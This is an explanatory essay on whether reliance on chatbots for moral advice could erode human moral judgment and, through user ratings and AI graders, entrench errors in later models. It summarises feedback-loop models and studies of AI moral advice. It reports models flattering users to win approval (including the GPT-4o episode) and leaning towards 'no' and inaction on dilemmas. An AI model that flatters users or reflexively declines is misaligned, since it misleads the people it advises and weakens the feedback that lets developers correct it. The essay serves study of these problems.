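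A widespread decline in moral judgment would weaken this route the least. In the invented example above, one rater in six had to notice an omission before training would work against it. A single critic can notice a fault and point it out to other people, who then only have to recognize it, which is easier than finding it. Critics can also look at many answers together, as Cheng and colleagues did when they reported flattery in 11 models. Each flattering answer might have seemed merely kind on its own.

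However, they could call a model's answer flattering only because thousands of Reddit readers had already judged the quarrel. If those readers had asked chatbots how to vote, or had come to share the chatbots' standards, the gap between models and people would have shrunk and the study would have found less flattery.

Publishing a model's rules lets outsiders object to them, but the developer decides whether to act on their objections. An essay in Lawfare argues that Anthropic overstates the legitimacy of its constitution and plays down where the power to shape the model lies.

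### If documents set the values, does it matter what users notice?

The growing role of documents and AI graders is the most serious objection to this part of the argument. Even if Ana and every other user approved of the plan for the aunt, a grader working from the October Spec could still mark it down, because OpenAI's notion of care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, and the plan clearly affects the sister. The Spec also addresses the danger of relying on ratings. A passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* describes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" as failing where people most need it. The model is supposed to raise consequences that the user has overlooked, without deciding for the user.

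The objection succeeds against the simple version of the argument, in which the public loses its moral judgment and the loss passes to the next model through user ratings. A company could break that connection by giving ratings no weight on moral questions. It is not publicly known whether any company does so, and the GPT-4o episode shows that at least one gave ratings too much weight in 2025.

It is weaker against subtle errors, because somebody still has to apply the document. A grader instructed to "attend to those affected" may still overlook that a sister who lives nearby and earns little may have plans of her own. Examples can help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. In those cases the grader falls back on what it has already learned.

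In this way, an old error could persist even with a good constitution. Suppose the current model has learned to assign care by cost. When it ranks answers for its successor, it reads the principle about those affected, notes that the plan saves the family money, and ranks the plan first. The successor then learns the same habit, although the constitution has not changed and no human has approved the plan. Anthropic could catch this by having people check a sample of the rankings, or by using a grader that misses different errors. Both precautions work only if somebody can recognise the error. It is not known how often graders pass on moral errors of this kind, or what would happen over many rounds of training.

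The constitution's authors and reviewers also use AI. Askell and colleagues thank several Claude models for commenting on drafts and say that these models wrote the first draft of many passages. The authors also hope that future versions will contribute to the document that trains them. A first draft influences which considerations the later discussion covers, and the experiments on writing assistants found that people seldom notice a slant in suggested text.

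Still, this is weak evidence that the authors' judgment has suffered. Both lead authors trained as philosophers, they revised the text over several rounds, and dozens of other people read it. Critiquing a draft about what an AI should value is probably better moral practice than most jobs provide. A shared outlook is a more likely weakness than a lost skill. Most of the authors work for one company, and a view all 59 hold can pass straight into the rules, whereas a view held by 59 users among millions would barely affect the average. But if the authors discover a mistake, they can fix it by changing a sentence.

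The public also affects the documents indirectly. If users stop noticing a kind of moral error, they stop complaining about it, and OpenAI loses one of its main reasons to revise the Spec. The effect is slower than training on clicks, and a few attentive critics could make up for a large number of silent users.

Both companies expect to keep needing human correction. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs a model should make between values. Askell and colleagues warn that any given version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, and they want people to be able to find and correct these before they spread. Much of this correction falls to the relatively few people who write the rules, audit the graders and criticise the results. A decline in their judgment would do far more damage than a decline in Ana's, and none of the experiments on AI and moral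 judgment has tested people who do these jobs.

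## When would the cycle feed itself, and when would it die out?

If people notice fewer of a chatbot's moral errors, those errors become more common. Their frequency may then level off or keep rising. A small model with invented numbers illustrates what determines which of these happens.

Let *e* be the share of a chatbot's moral answers that are flawed, and *s* the share of those flaws that people notice. In each round of training, the developer repairs a share *c* of the noticed flaws, while new flaws appear in a share *g* of the answers. Then:

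- next *e* = *e* − *c* × *s* × *e* + *g*

The share of flawed answers stops changing once repairs cancel the new flaws, at *e* = *g* / (*c* × *s*). Suppose new flaws appear in 1 per cent of answers each round, the developer repairs half of the flaws people notice, and people notice 80 per cent of them. The share then settles at 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.8), or 2.5 per cent of answers. If people come to notice only 40 per cent of flaws, the share rises to 5 per cent and stops there.

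| Time | Flawed answers | Flaws people notice, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in *s* | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Just after it | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 3 rounds later | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 10 rounds later | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Eventually | 5.0% | 2.0% |

Counting complaints would mislead a developer. Complaints halve at first, which looks like an improvement, but then gradually return to their old level and stay there, although the chatbot now makes twice as many errors. In this model the noticed flaws always settle at *g* / *c*, however observant people are, so the number of complaints is not a lasting sign of the problem. Planted errors would reveal it, because they measure *s* directly.

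### When fewer complaints lead to more trust

Errors keep growing only if *s* keeps falling. It could fall for reasons outside the cycle, such as each generation getting less practice than the last. But the cycle feeds itself only if noticing fewer errors leads people to rely on the chatbot more, which lowers *s* again.

Even then, the errors can level off. Suppose *s* depends partly on how many flaws people noticed in the previous round. Errors still level off if a 10 per cent drop in noticed flaws lowers *s* by less than 10 per cent, but they keep growing if it lowers *s* by more.

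In the example above, if halving the number of flaws people notice makes them about 30 per cent less observant, the error rate climbs to 5.2 per cent and then returns to 5 per cent. If it makes them about 65 per cent less observant, they notice fewer than 1 flaw in 100 within three rounds, and the error rate then rises by almost one percentage point per round.

Hardly anyone has measured how strongly people respond. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people made the same kind of choice five times. An AI predicted what they would choose, and after each round they saw how its prediction had turned out. People adapted their choices to the predictions, which raised the AI's accuracy from 51 to 59 per cent. Their belief in its accuracy stayed at about 58 per cent, so the AI's better record did not increase their trust in it, at least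 over five rounds.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of 7,200 trials with 240 participants, found that people's reported beliefs often did not change at all after feedback. Some participants may have rounded their answers, or changed their minds too little for it to show on a slider.

Neither result concerns moral advice. If people are this slow to change their trust, a run of good answers won't quickly make them careless, which makes a runaway cycle less likely. But people who already rely heavily on a chatbot would also be slow to start checking again when its answers got worse.

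Trust may also depend on whether the assistant agrees with its user, not only on its errors. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant learns its user's values, and its influence pulls the user back towards the values it has learned. Meanwhile, society changes, and so do the values that work well in it. In this model, people keep using the assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if both have fallen behind these changes. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, call this a trust trap.

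If society changes at a steady speed *v*, their formula for how far a person's values lag behind comes to:

- lag = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

Here *w* is how fast people learn from their own experience, *α* is the strength of the assistant's influence, and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user. With the paper's default settings (*v* = 0.002, *w* = 0.05, and *α* and *λ* both 0.1), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without an assistant. But the user and the assistant differ by only 0.02, so the chance in the model that the user keeps using the assistant is 99.8 per cent.

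Flattery strengthens the trap because it hides disagreement. If an assistant hid four fifths of its disagreement with people, they would turn to it 82 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a frank assistant that disagreed with them just as much.

In this model, if atrophy makes people learn half as well from their own experience, *w* halves and the lag doubles. The lag then stops growing, as the errors did in the first example. In a 150-step simulation of a sudden change in society, the people with the most influential assistants still lagged far behind at the end. For one person and one assistant, though, the equations imply that the gap eventually closes if society stops changing, unless the person has stopped learning altogether.

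The model also measures how well values fit current society, not whether they are right. Someone who became crueller more slowly than their society would count as badly adapted.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known model of a runaway loop, in which an AI learns from people who are also learning from it. The people in this model don't lose any ability. One AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes a new measurement every round, with some random error, and hears about other people's beliefs only through the AI. The AI pools everyone's beliefs and announces the result.

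People treat this announcement as independent evidence, although their own earlier beliefs went into it. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become too confident, and the AI then learns from that confidence. Suppose Ana has a vague feeling that the nearest relative should look after her aunt, and approves of an answer along those lines. Her approval makes the chatbot slightly more confident in that answer, and when it later expresses this confidence to her, she takes it as confirmation. An ordinary hunch can start the loop, without the kind of persuasive wrong argument that worried Wei Dai.

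Whether the loop grows depends on how much the AI and each person trust each other's beliefs. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of *λ*₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it.

To see where the threshold comes from, follow one unit of confidence as it leaves the AI. Each person takes on *λ*₂ units. The AI then learns from that person and takes back *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ units. With *N* − 1 people, the total that comes back is (*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂. The loop amplifies itself if more comes back than went out:

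- (*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

Suppose a group has 100 people and one AI (*N* = 101). If both trust values are 0.09, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. Each trip returns 81 per cent of the confidence, so only 12 per cent of the original unit is left after ten trips. The cycle dies out, and the group's belief approaches the truth as measurements accumulate. If both values are 0.12, the product is 1.44, and one unit of confidence grows to 38 after ten trips. Real evidence accumulates much more slowly, so new measurements soon have almost no effect and the belief stops changing.

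Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group is certain to settle on a false value, where "false" means anything other than exactly right. The value it settles on depends mostly on the earliest measurements, so it could be nearly correct if those were accurate.

The condition does not depend on how good people's judgment is. If everyone's measurements become twice as noisy, the frozen belief will probably be further from the truth, but the threshold does not change. People in the model also never become worse at judging. Each person's own measurements, taken alone, point closer and closer to the truth, while the belief the person holds stays wrong. The model therefore supports a loop driven by deference more directly than one driven by atrophy.

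Atrophy could still push a group over the threshold if people out of practice trusted the AI more. With *λ*₁ at 0.09, raising *λ*₂ from 0.09 to 0.12 lifts the product from 0.81 to 1.08.

In the model, the AI adds up everyone's confidence, so more users always mean a stronger loop, and with millions of users almost any trust in the AI might seem enough to make it run away. Qiu and colleagues reply that people trust large groups less, since a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. A developer might also give user feedback a fixed total weight, however many users there are. If that total is 1, the loop runs away only if people on average trust the AI more than they trust themselves. That may be true of the small group who treat a chatbot as the arbiter of right and wrong, but probably not of most users.

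The proof also holds when trust changes slowly, as long as trust stays high enough to keep the loop above the threshold. It does not cover people who catch the AI in a mistake and stop trusting it.

### Simulations and chat logs

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with language models in place of people. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, opinions on a debate taken from Reddit, such as whether a shrinking population is good for future generations. In each round, these agents consulted an "authority" that they believed to be an expert. The authority was another copy of the same model, and it formed its views by reading the agents' opinions.

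On all four topics, the agents' views converged and the group ended near one extreme. In a debate about Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice who stayed on the court despite a second cancer diagnosis, the average view began near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. After 200 rounds, nearly all the agents were around 0.9.

Pooling opinions that average 0.5 should produce something close to 0.5, so the model's own leanings probably drove part of the shift. Real people also differ from one another far more than copies of one small model do. Lock-in also requires people to resist contrary evidence, but Qiu and colleagues leave introducing new evidence to future simulations.

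The researchers looked for signs of the same process among real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through a website over a year. They used AI models to extract 5.4 million concepts from these conversations, then arranged the concepts in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches. Their main measure was how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages tended to be, counting only concepts connected with morality, politics or religion.

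Over the year, this diversity fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant, so the results don't support a general decline.

The other test used the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If new versions learn from users and then influence them, diversity should start falling faster after each switch. On the main measure, it did after all three switches. Other measures mostly showed the same pattern, but their results were unclear for the last GPT-3.5 version. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

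Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. They could not rule out other changes that happened around the same time, and they don't know why diversity dropped. A new model version also differs from the old one in many ways besides what it has learned from users. The measure tracks what people talk about, not what they conclude, so a thousand users who all ask about abortion would score as uniform even if they disagreed completely.

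No later study appears to have repeated the WildChat analysis or tested the loop by randomly assigning people to different chatbots over several rounds of training. Later work is mostly theoretical, and some of it makes a runaway loop look less likely.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one piece of evidence. They then repeatedly average their views with those of the people they know and with the output of an AI trained on the whole population. The group's final view is always a weighted average of the views people started with, and the AI can only change the weights. Confidence therefore can't grow without limit as it does in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

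That can still do harm. Suppose two thirds of people belong to one community, and two people are five times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same community. Even without AI, the larger community has 76 per cent of the influence. An AI makes the imbalance worse if more than 80 per cent of its training weight comes from that community.

The speed of retraining also matters. An AI that updates very quickly learns mostly from beliefs it has just shaped, and practically no choice of training weights improves the outcome across a range of social networks and patterns of use, but some choices of weights do improve it across that range if the AI updates slowly enough. Human judgments reach a model at very different speeds depending on the route, so on this account training on last week's clicks is riskier than revising a document every few months.

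### A loop that runs on lost effort

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model something closer to atrophy in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that effort often produces two kinds of knowledge at once. Someone who works out how to invest her savings learns what suits her, but also something about finance in general, some of which reaches other people. If an AI gives her good personal advice, she has much less reason to make the effort. She loses nothing at first, but she stops adding to the general knowledge that both people and the AI rely on.

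If people readily cut their effort, a community in this model can end up in two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. As the AI becomes more accurate, a smaller setback is enough to push the community towards the state with none. Beyond a certain accuracy, the community ends up with no general knowledge, however much it had at the start. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this collapse less likely. If AI can generate useful knowledge without people, some knowledge survives.

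By analogy, when Ana and her siblings argue about who should look after their aunt, they settle one case and also learn something about what relatives can ask of each other. If they all consult chatbots instead, that shared understanding may weaken, and raters, critics and the people who write rules for AI draw on it too. Acemoglu and his co-authors don't discuss moral judgment, however. People in their model live for a single period, so the community's stock of knowledge shrinks, but nobody loses a skill they once had.

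Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, stress that whether the collapse happens depends on how sharply people cut their effort as AI improves. The original paper doesn't estimate this. The first illustration depended on a very similar unknown, which was how much less people notice once they see fewer errors. Kallel and El Louadi also say that people may put the effort they save into harder problems, which could add to shared knowledge.

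They think the best evidence for the loop is that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But a count of public questions doesn't show whether programmers have stopped reasoning about such problems or are doing the same reasoning in private chats.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts, with no overlap between generations and no variety in what people want. She argues that adding overlap and variety would change the model's conclusions about stability. A grandmother who learned to settle family quarrels long before chatbots existed can still teach her grandchildren, and some people enjoy arguing about right and wrong however good the chatbot is. This protection is real but may weaken over time, because future grandmothers will have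 grown up with chatbots.

### What could stop a runaway cycle?

Independent evidence is the most obvious way to stop the cycle, but it works only if people or the AI can tell it apart from existing beliefs repeated back to them. In the model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, people take a fresh measurement every round and still end up wrong because they give it too little weight.

Developers may be able to train models to discount reports that only repeat what the models said earlier. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a simulation in which an AI's report came back to it over three rounds, through simulated people who repeated it without adding anything new. Training models to discount these repeats reduced the resulting drift and errors by 65 to 91 per cent on average, depending on the model and the measure. However, the origin of the simulated reports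 was known, which is not true of users' ratings.

People can also break the loop by thinking again when the AI's answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises simulations of Rogers' paradox, a puzzle from the study of cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, so people copy until few are left who learn anything new, and the group ends up no better off than if nobody could copy. The paradox remained when the simulations added an AI to copy from, but disappeared when people could override the AI and relearn after a failed copy. Relearning helps less with moral questions, because people often don't find out that an answer failed.

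A public scandal makes failures visible to everyone at once. In the small model from the beginning of this section, suppose that errors have settled at 5 per cent and that, for one round, a scandal makes people as observant as they used to be. Errors fall to 4 per cent, but attention then fades, and about half of the improvement is gone three rounds later. One scandal therefore has little lasting effect unless it leads to a permanent change, such as regular testing.

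Scandals also tend to expose crude errors, like GPT-4o's flattery, but that still limits how far a runaway cycle can go. As flaws accumulate, some should become obvious enough for almost anyone to notice, and *s* would rise again. This limit doesn't apply to errors that stay subtle, so a slow build-up of small omissions is more plausible than a slide into advice that most people today would find monstrous.

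Rival models can weaken the loop by splitting users between them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, one AI and 100 people were well above the threshold with both trust values at 0.12. If four AIs have 25 users each and learn only from their own users, the product for each is 25 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.36, and the loops die out. This assumes that trust stays the same, but an assistant that learns mainly from one person may give that person's views much more weight. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation can merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

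The rival chatbots also have to be independent. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* is mainly about models that train on text written by other models. If four chatbots learn from one another's answers, they are closer to one chatbot with 100 users than to four independent ones.

Disagreement between communities helps for a similar reason. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues compared a single AI for everyone with separate ones, each trained on the people who know most about a particular topic. The separate ones improved learning on every topic, and replacing them with the single AI worsened learning on at least one. In a community where people would never assign a relative's care without asking her, someone is likely to object to the chatbot's plan. Other people can learn from that objection, but only while the communities still talk to each other.

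Individuals have little incentive to apply any of these brakes. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that accepting AI output unchecked can be sensible for each person but bad for everyone, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If Ana checks the plan carefully, she does all the work, while millions of strangers share any improvement in the next model. Hila expects institutional rules and communication between users to counteract this. The argument is conceptual, and it is slightly too pessimistic about moral advice, because Ana has to live with her sister afterwards and so has her own reason to check.

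### When moral AI loses its users

Reliance on AI can also die out without anyone's judgment improving. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes a population in which moral AI first encourages cooperation and then loses all its users.

The model makes some strong assumptions. Strangers meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at an extra 3 and are willing to cooperate if they expect the other person to. Nobody can see which type another person is.

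In the game, every player has an AI act for them. Players choose either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, and each player sees which kind the other has chosen. Over time, whichever type of player earns more becomes more common.

Without AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. With moral AI, some of them cooperate once they exceed one sixth, because choosing the moral AI proves that they will cooperate. If they make up a third, 60 per cent of them use the moral AI, and selfish people take advantage of those who do. By the model's formulas, selfish people earn 1.8 on average and conditional cooperators earn 1.16, so conditional cooperators become rarer. This makes the moral AI less worthwhile, and the last of them stop using it when they fall to one sixth of the population.

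In the atrophy argument, reliance and errors grow together, but here reliance falls to zero and the population ends up with half as many cooperators as before. A fall in the use of moral AI would therefore be poor evidence that people had recovered their own moral judgment.

The two arguments are compatible, though, because they concern different things. Nobody in Ao and Wu's model loses a skill or changes their mind, and Ao and Wu say explicitly that the effect is not an erosion of anyone's preferences. The AI in their model also acts for people, whereas Ana's chatbot only advises her.

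The result depends heavily on whether people can see each other's AI and avoid bad partners. If players see the other's choice only half the time, moral AI is worth using only when cooperators exceed a third of the population, so the decline in cooperators stops at a third. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user cheat, it stays attractive for longer and the decline goes further.

Letting people refuse to play changes the result most. Everyone, including selfish people, can then end up using the moral AI and refusing to play with anyone who doesn't. In that outcome, cooperators and selfish people earn the same, and the cooperators stop declining. In other possible outcomes the cooperators keep declining, and the model doesn't determine which outcome a real population would reach.

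## Can AI help make up for weaker human judgment, or protect it?

Ana could lose some of her moral judgment and still make better decisions than before, because she now has a chatbot to help her. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) point out in *Rage against the authority machines* that people can't take in all the relevant information, that gut reactions mislead them, and that they often fail to do what they know is right. An AI adviser could mention, to someone giving to a charity at home because its cause is moving, that the money would do more good elsewhere. If such help improves decisions overall, losing the unaided skill may matter no more than losing mental arithmetic, since people get more sums right with a calculator than in their heads.

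Landes, Voinea and Uszkai reply that moral skill is valuable in itself, so getting better at something else can't make up for losing it. A person who cares only about good decisions can reject that reply. A more practical concern is that a chatbot's developer can't prove that its moral answers are correct, so correcting its values depends, at least in the end, on what people judge to be right. By contrast, a public that can't add does no harm to the next calculator, because its maker can prove that it adds correctly without asking customers.

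*Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks that using AI to act as if one were more intelligent is easier than becoming more capable through it. Ana can arrange her aunt's care well by acting as if she had good judgment, but to correct the chatbot she needs some judgment that doesn't come from it.

### Is AI moral advice better than human advice?

People who read AI moral advice tend to rate it highly. In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two colleagues had 900 people recruited online rate advice from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The raters found the AI's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The Decoder reports that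 the study used 50 dilemmas and the raters saw no significant difference in nuance.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) made a similar comparison with raters who included some who knew more about ethics. They took 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column and showed GPT-4 one of his replies so that it would imitate his style. The raters were 17 academics and clergy, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online, and none knew who had written which advice. They rated the two sources about equally useful, but when they had to choose, they preferred the AI's advice 57 per cent of the time. The online participants chose it in 60 per cent of cases, the experts in 56 per cent and the students in 51 per cent. Of these three groups, only the online participants had a figure clearly above half.

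A second experiment, with 642 people, suggests that distrust of AI advice fades quickly once people read it. Before seeing any advice, 73 per cent said they would rather get it from a human expert than from AI. Among those who read both answers and were told the source of each, 53 per cent preferred the human's.

High ratings don't establish that the advice is sound, because the raters had no correct answers to compare it with. Meincke and colleagues asked which advice was more useful, and a reader can find advice useful because it is clear and comforting. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that someone reading quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about at length and had good reasons for. Using experts in the second comparison partly addresses this objection, but there were only 17 of them.

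Style may also affect the ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, and the adults rated GPT-4's higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to GPT-4's writing style. Giving GPT-4 Appiah's prose as a model reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who did this, told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can persuade people that its ethical advice is good.

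### Faults that no single answer reveals

Some faults become visible only when someone compares several answers. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to people and to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the first study, 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 dilemmas about cooperation, such as whether to save water in a drought. On the moral dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did. This is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from failing to act.

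The models were also biased towards inaction in the dilemmas about helping others. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act, while the models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99 per cent of the time when it didn't.

The second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards "no", whatever the question. The third, with 491 people, used everyday problems adapted from Reddit. There, the average gap between answers to a question and to its opposite was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. A chatbot with this bias might say no when Ana asks whether to move her aunt into a care home, and no again when she asks whether to keep her aunt at home. She would normally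 ask only one of these questions, and either answer would look reasonable.

Cheung and colleagues then compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. A version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did one trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, quotes Maier's conclusion that people's ratings of responses are "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases".

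If that is right, correction can fail even when raters' judgment is good, because each rater sees only one answer at a time. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and the study didn't test whether the biased advice changed anyone's mind.

Newer models have different biases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models to separate several possible causes of a "no" answer. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", made up of 0.70 for the word "no" and 0.21 for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but it leaned by 0.42 towards endorsing whatever the question proposed once Huang balanced wording and order.

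Huang also had the models answer in free text, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Two other AI models classified the decision in each answer and agreed in 99.3 per cent of cases. The decisions closely matched the original models' separate ratings of each option. So a model can have a fairly stable moral view that a yes-or-no question distorts. But Huang described both courses of action to the models, whereas Ana often asks about only one.

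Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested omission bias in eight models with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer and a friend is ready to kill it painlessly. In the first version the friend waits for the driver's word, and in the second the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. If a model advises the driver to do nothing in both versions, the deer is left to suffer in the first and killed in the second. Individual models advised doing nothing in both versions of 6 to 55 per cent of pairs, with an average of 30 per cent. The researchers had picked pairs likely to provoke this bias, and the average was about 12 per cent in the pairs they left out.

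Doing nothing always meant answering "no" in this test, so part of the apparent omission bias may be the preference for "no" that Huang measured. Omission bias also may not always be a mistake, since many people sincerely think that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

The test does show one way AI systems could make up for weak human judgment. A computer can ask a model thousands of paired questions and flag the contradictions, which takes no moral skill, and developers can then try to reduce them. Asking the models to state a moral principle before answering lowered the average rate of omission bias, while asking them to answer first and then argue against themselves raised it. But a contradiction shows only that at least one of two answers is wrong, and somebody still has to decide which. A model that always assigns care to the relative whose care costs the least would also pass the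 test, because its answers would be consistent.

### How much can an AI reviewer make up for?

An AI reviewer that checks a chatbot's answers can compensate for weaker human judgment if it catches errors that people miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person catches 60 per cent of moral flaws, an AI reviewer catches 70 per cent, and their misses are statistically independent. They both miss the same flaw in 12 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.3), so together they catch 88 per cent.

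| Kind of flaw | Person catches | AI reviewer catches | At least one catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, person in practice | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| Independent, person out of practice | 30% | 70% | 79% |
| Shared with the reviewer, person in practice | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Shared with the reviewer, person out of practice | 30% | 0% | 30% |

For independent flaws, the objection about mental arithmetic is largely right. Halving the person's catch rate raises the number of missed flaws from 12 in 100 to 21, but the person and the reviewer together still catch far more than the person used to catch alone.

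The reviewer doesn't help catch flaws it shares with the chatbot, such as treating cost as the only thing that matters in family care. Only the person can then catch them, and detection falls by half.

These shared flaws also build up over time. In the earlier model of repeated training, suppose each round adds independent flaws to 0.8 per cent of answers and shared flaws to 0.2 per cent, and the developer repairs half of the flaws that are caught. If the share of flaws the person catches falls from 60 to 30 per cent, independent flaws rise slightly, from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent of answers, while shared flaws double, from about 0.7 to 1.3 per cent. Shared flaws then make up two fifths of all remaining flaws, although they are only a fifth of those added each round.

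How often models share flaws matters a great deal, and the evidence is mixed. Cheung and colleagues tested models from three companies, and all leaned towards inaction, so a reviewing model from a rival company might well approve of advice to do nothing. But *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found a large difference between two OpenAI models, each asked 1,000 times whether to push a man off a footbridge to save others. GPT-4o never advised pushing him, while o1-mini did so 40 per cent of the time. Two models that disagree this much probably don't miss all the same problems. Neither study measured how often one model overlooks another's moral errors, which a developer would need to know.

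The person has to be independent too. The reviewer catches 70 of every 100 flaws, so the person adds something only by catching some of the other 30. Someone who sees the reviewer's approval before reading the answer may stop looking for flaws, and then they add nothing, however good their judgment is. Developers could avoid this with little extra work by showing people the answer first and the reviewer's opinion afterwards.

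### When is it right to defer to AI?

If the chatbot is usually right, perhaps Ana should adopt its verdicts and set her own reasons aside. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this view AI preemptionism. It extends an idea about human experts that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski and others have defended. The main argument for it is the adviser's track record.

Suppose every question has two possible answers, the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time and Ana 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases they disagree 34 times, and the chatbot is right in 27 of those. If Ana always follows it, she is right in 90 cases. If she gives her own opinion some weight by overruling the chatbot in a random half of their disagreements, she is right in only 80.

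But if she could tell which 7 disagreements she was right about, she would be right in 97 cases. Overruling the chatbot improves her record as long as she is right more than half the time she does it. So even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to stay able to recognise the chatbot's mistakes.

Lange rejects preemptionism, partly because AI systems seldom show the hesitation or incoherence that would reveal a human expert's limits. Users may also assume that the AI has already considered everything they know. He thinks people should treat its output as a weighty reason to consider alongside their own. In practice, they would defer by default but hold back in four situations:

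- the question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- they have a reason of their own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Ana could use the last of these if she realised that nobody had asked her sister. Lange argues that looking for such exceptions would keep experts in practice. This may be too optimistic, since people who defer by default and seldom find an exception could easily stop looking. He also thinks that few current systems are reliable enough to deserve default deference. His examples come from fields such as medicine and finance, where an expert can often find out later whether the system was right.

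Moral advisers have no comparable track record. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that was trained on one medical ethicist's judgments to advise doctors. It needed a definite answer for every training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its trainer would say. Even if its predictions were accurate, a doctor would have reason to defer to it only if the doctor already had grounds to trust the trainer.

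People also disagree about whether a correct verdict is worth less when a person borrows it without understanding why it is correct. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai draw on the philosopher Alison Hills, who argues that people who understand why something is wrong can apply that understanding to new cases. If the chatbot had told Ana to ask her sister, Ana would have treated her sister fairly. But unless she also understood that people deserve a say in plans for their own time, she might not have thought to ask her brother the next time a plan depended on him.

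Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite another objection to moral deference, from the philosopher Iskra Fileva. She thinks that people owe it to their community to use their own moral reasoning, and that those who don't are free-riding on those who do. Hila makes a similar point about people who leave the checking of AI output to others. Writers on virtue also object that people can't develop good character by following instructions.

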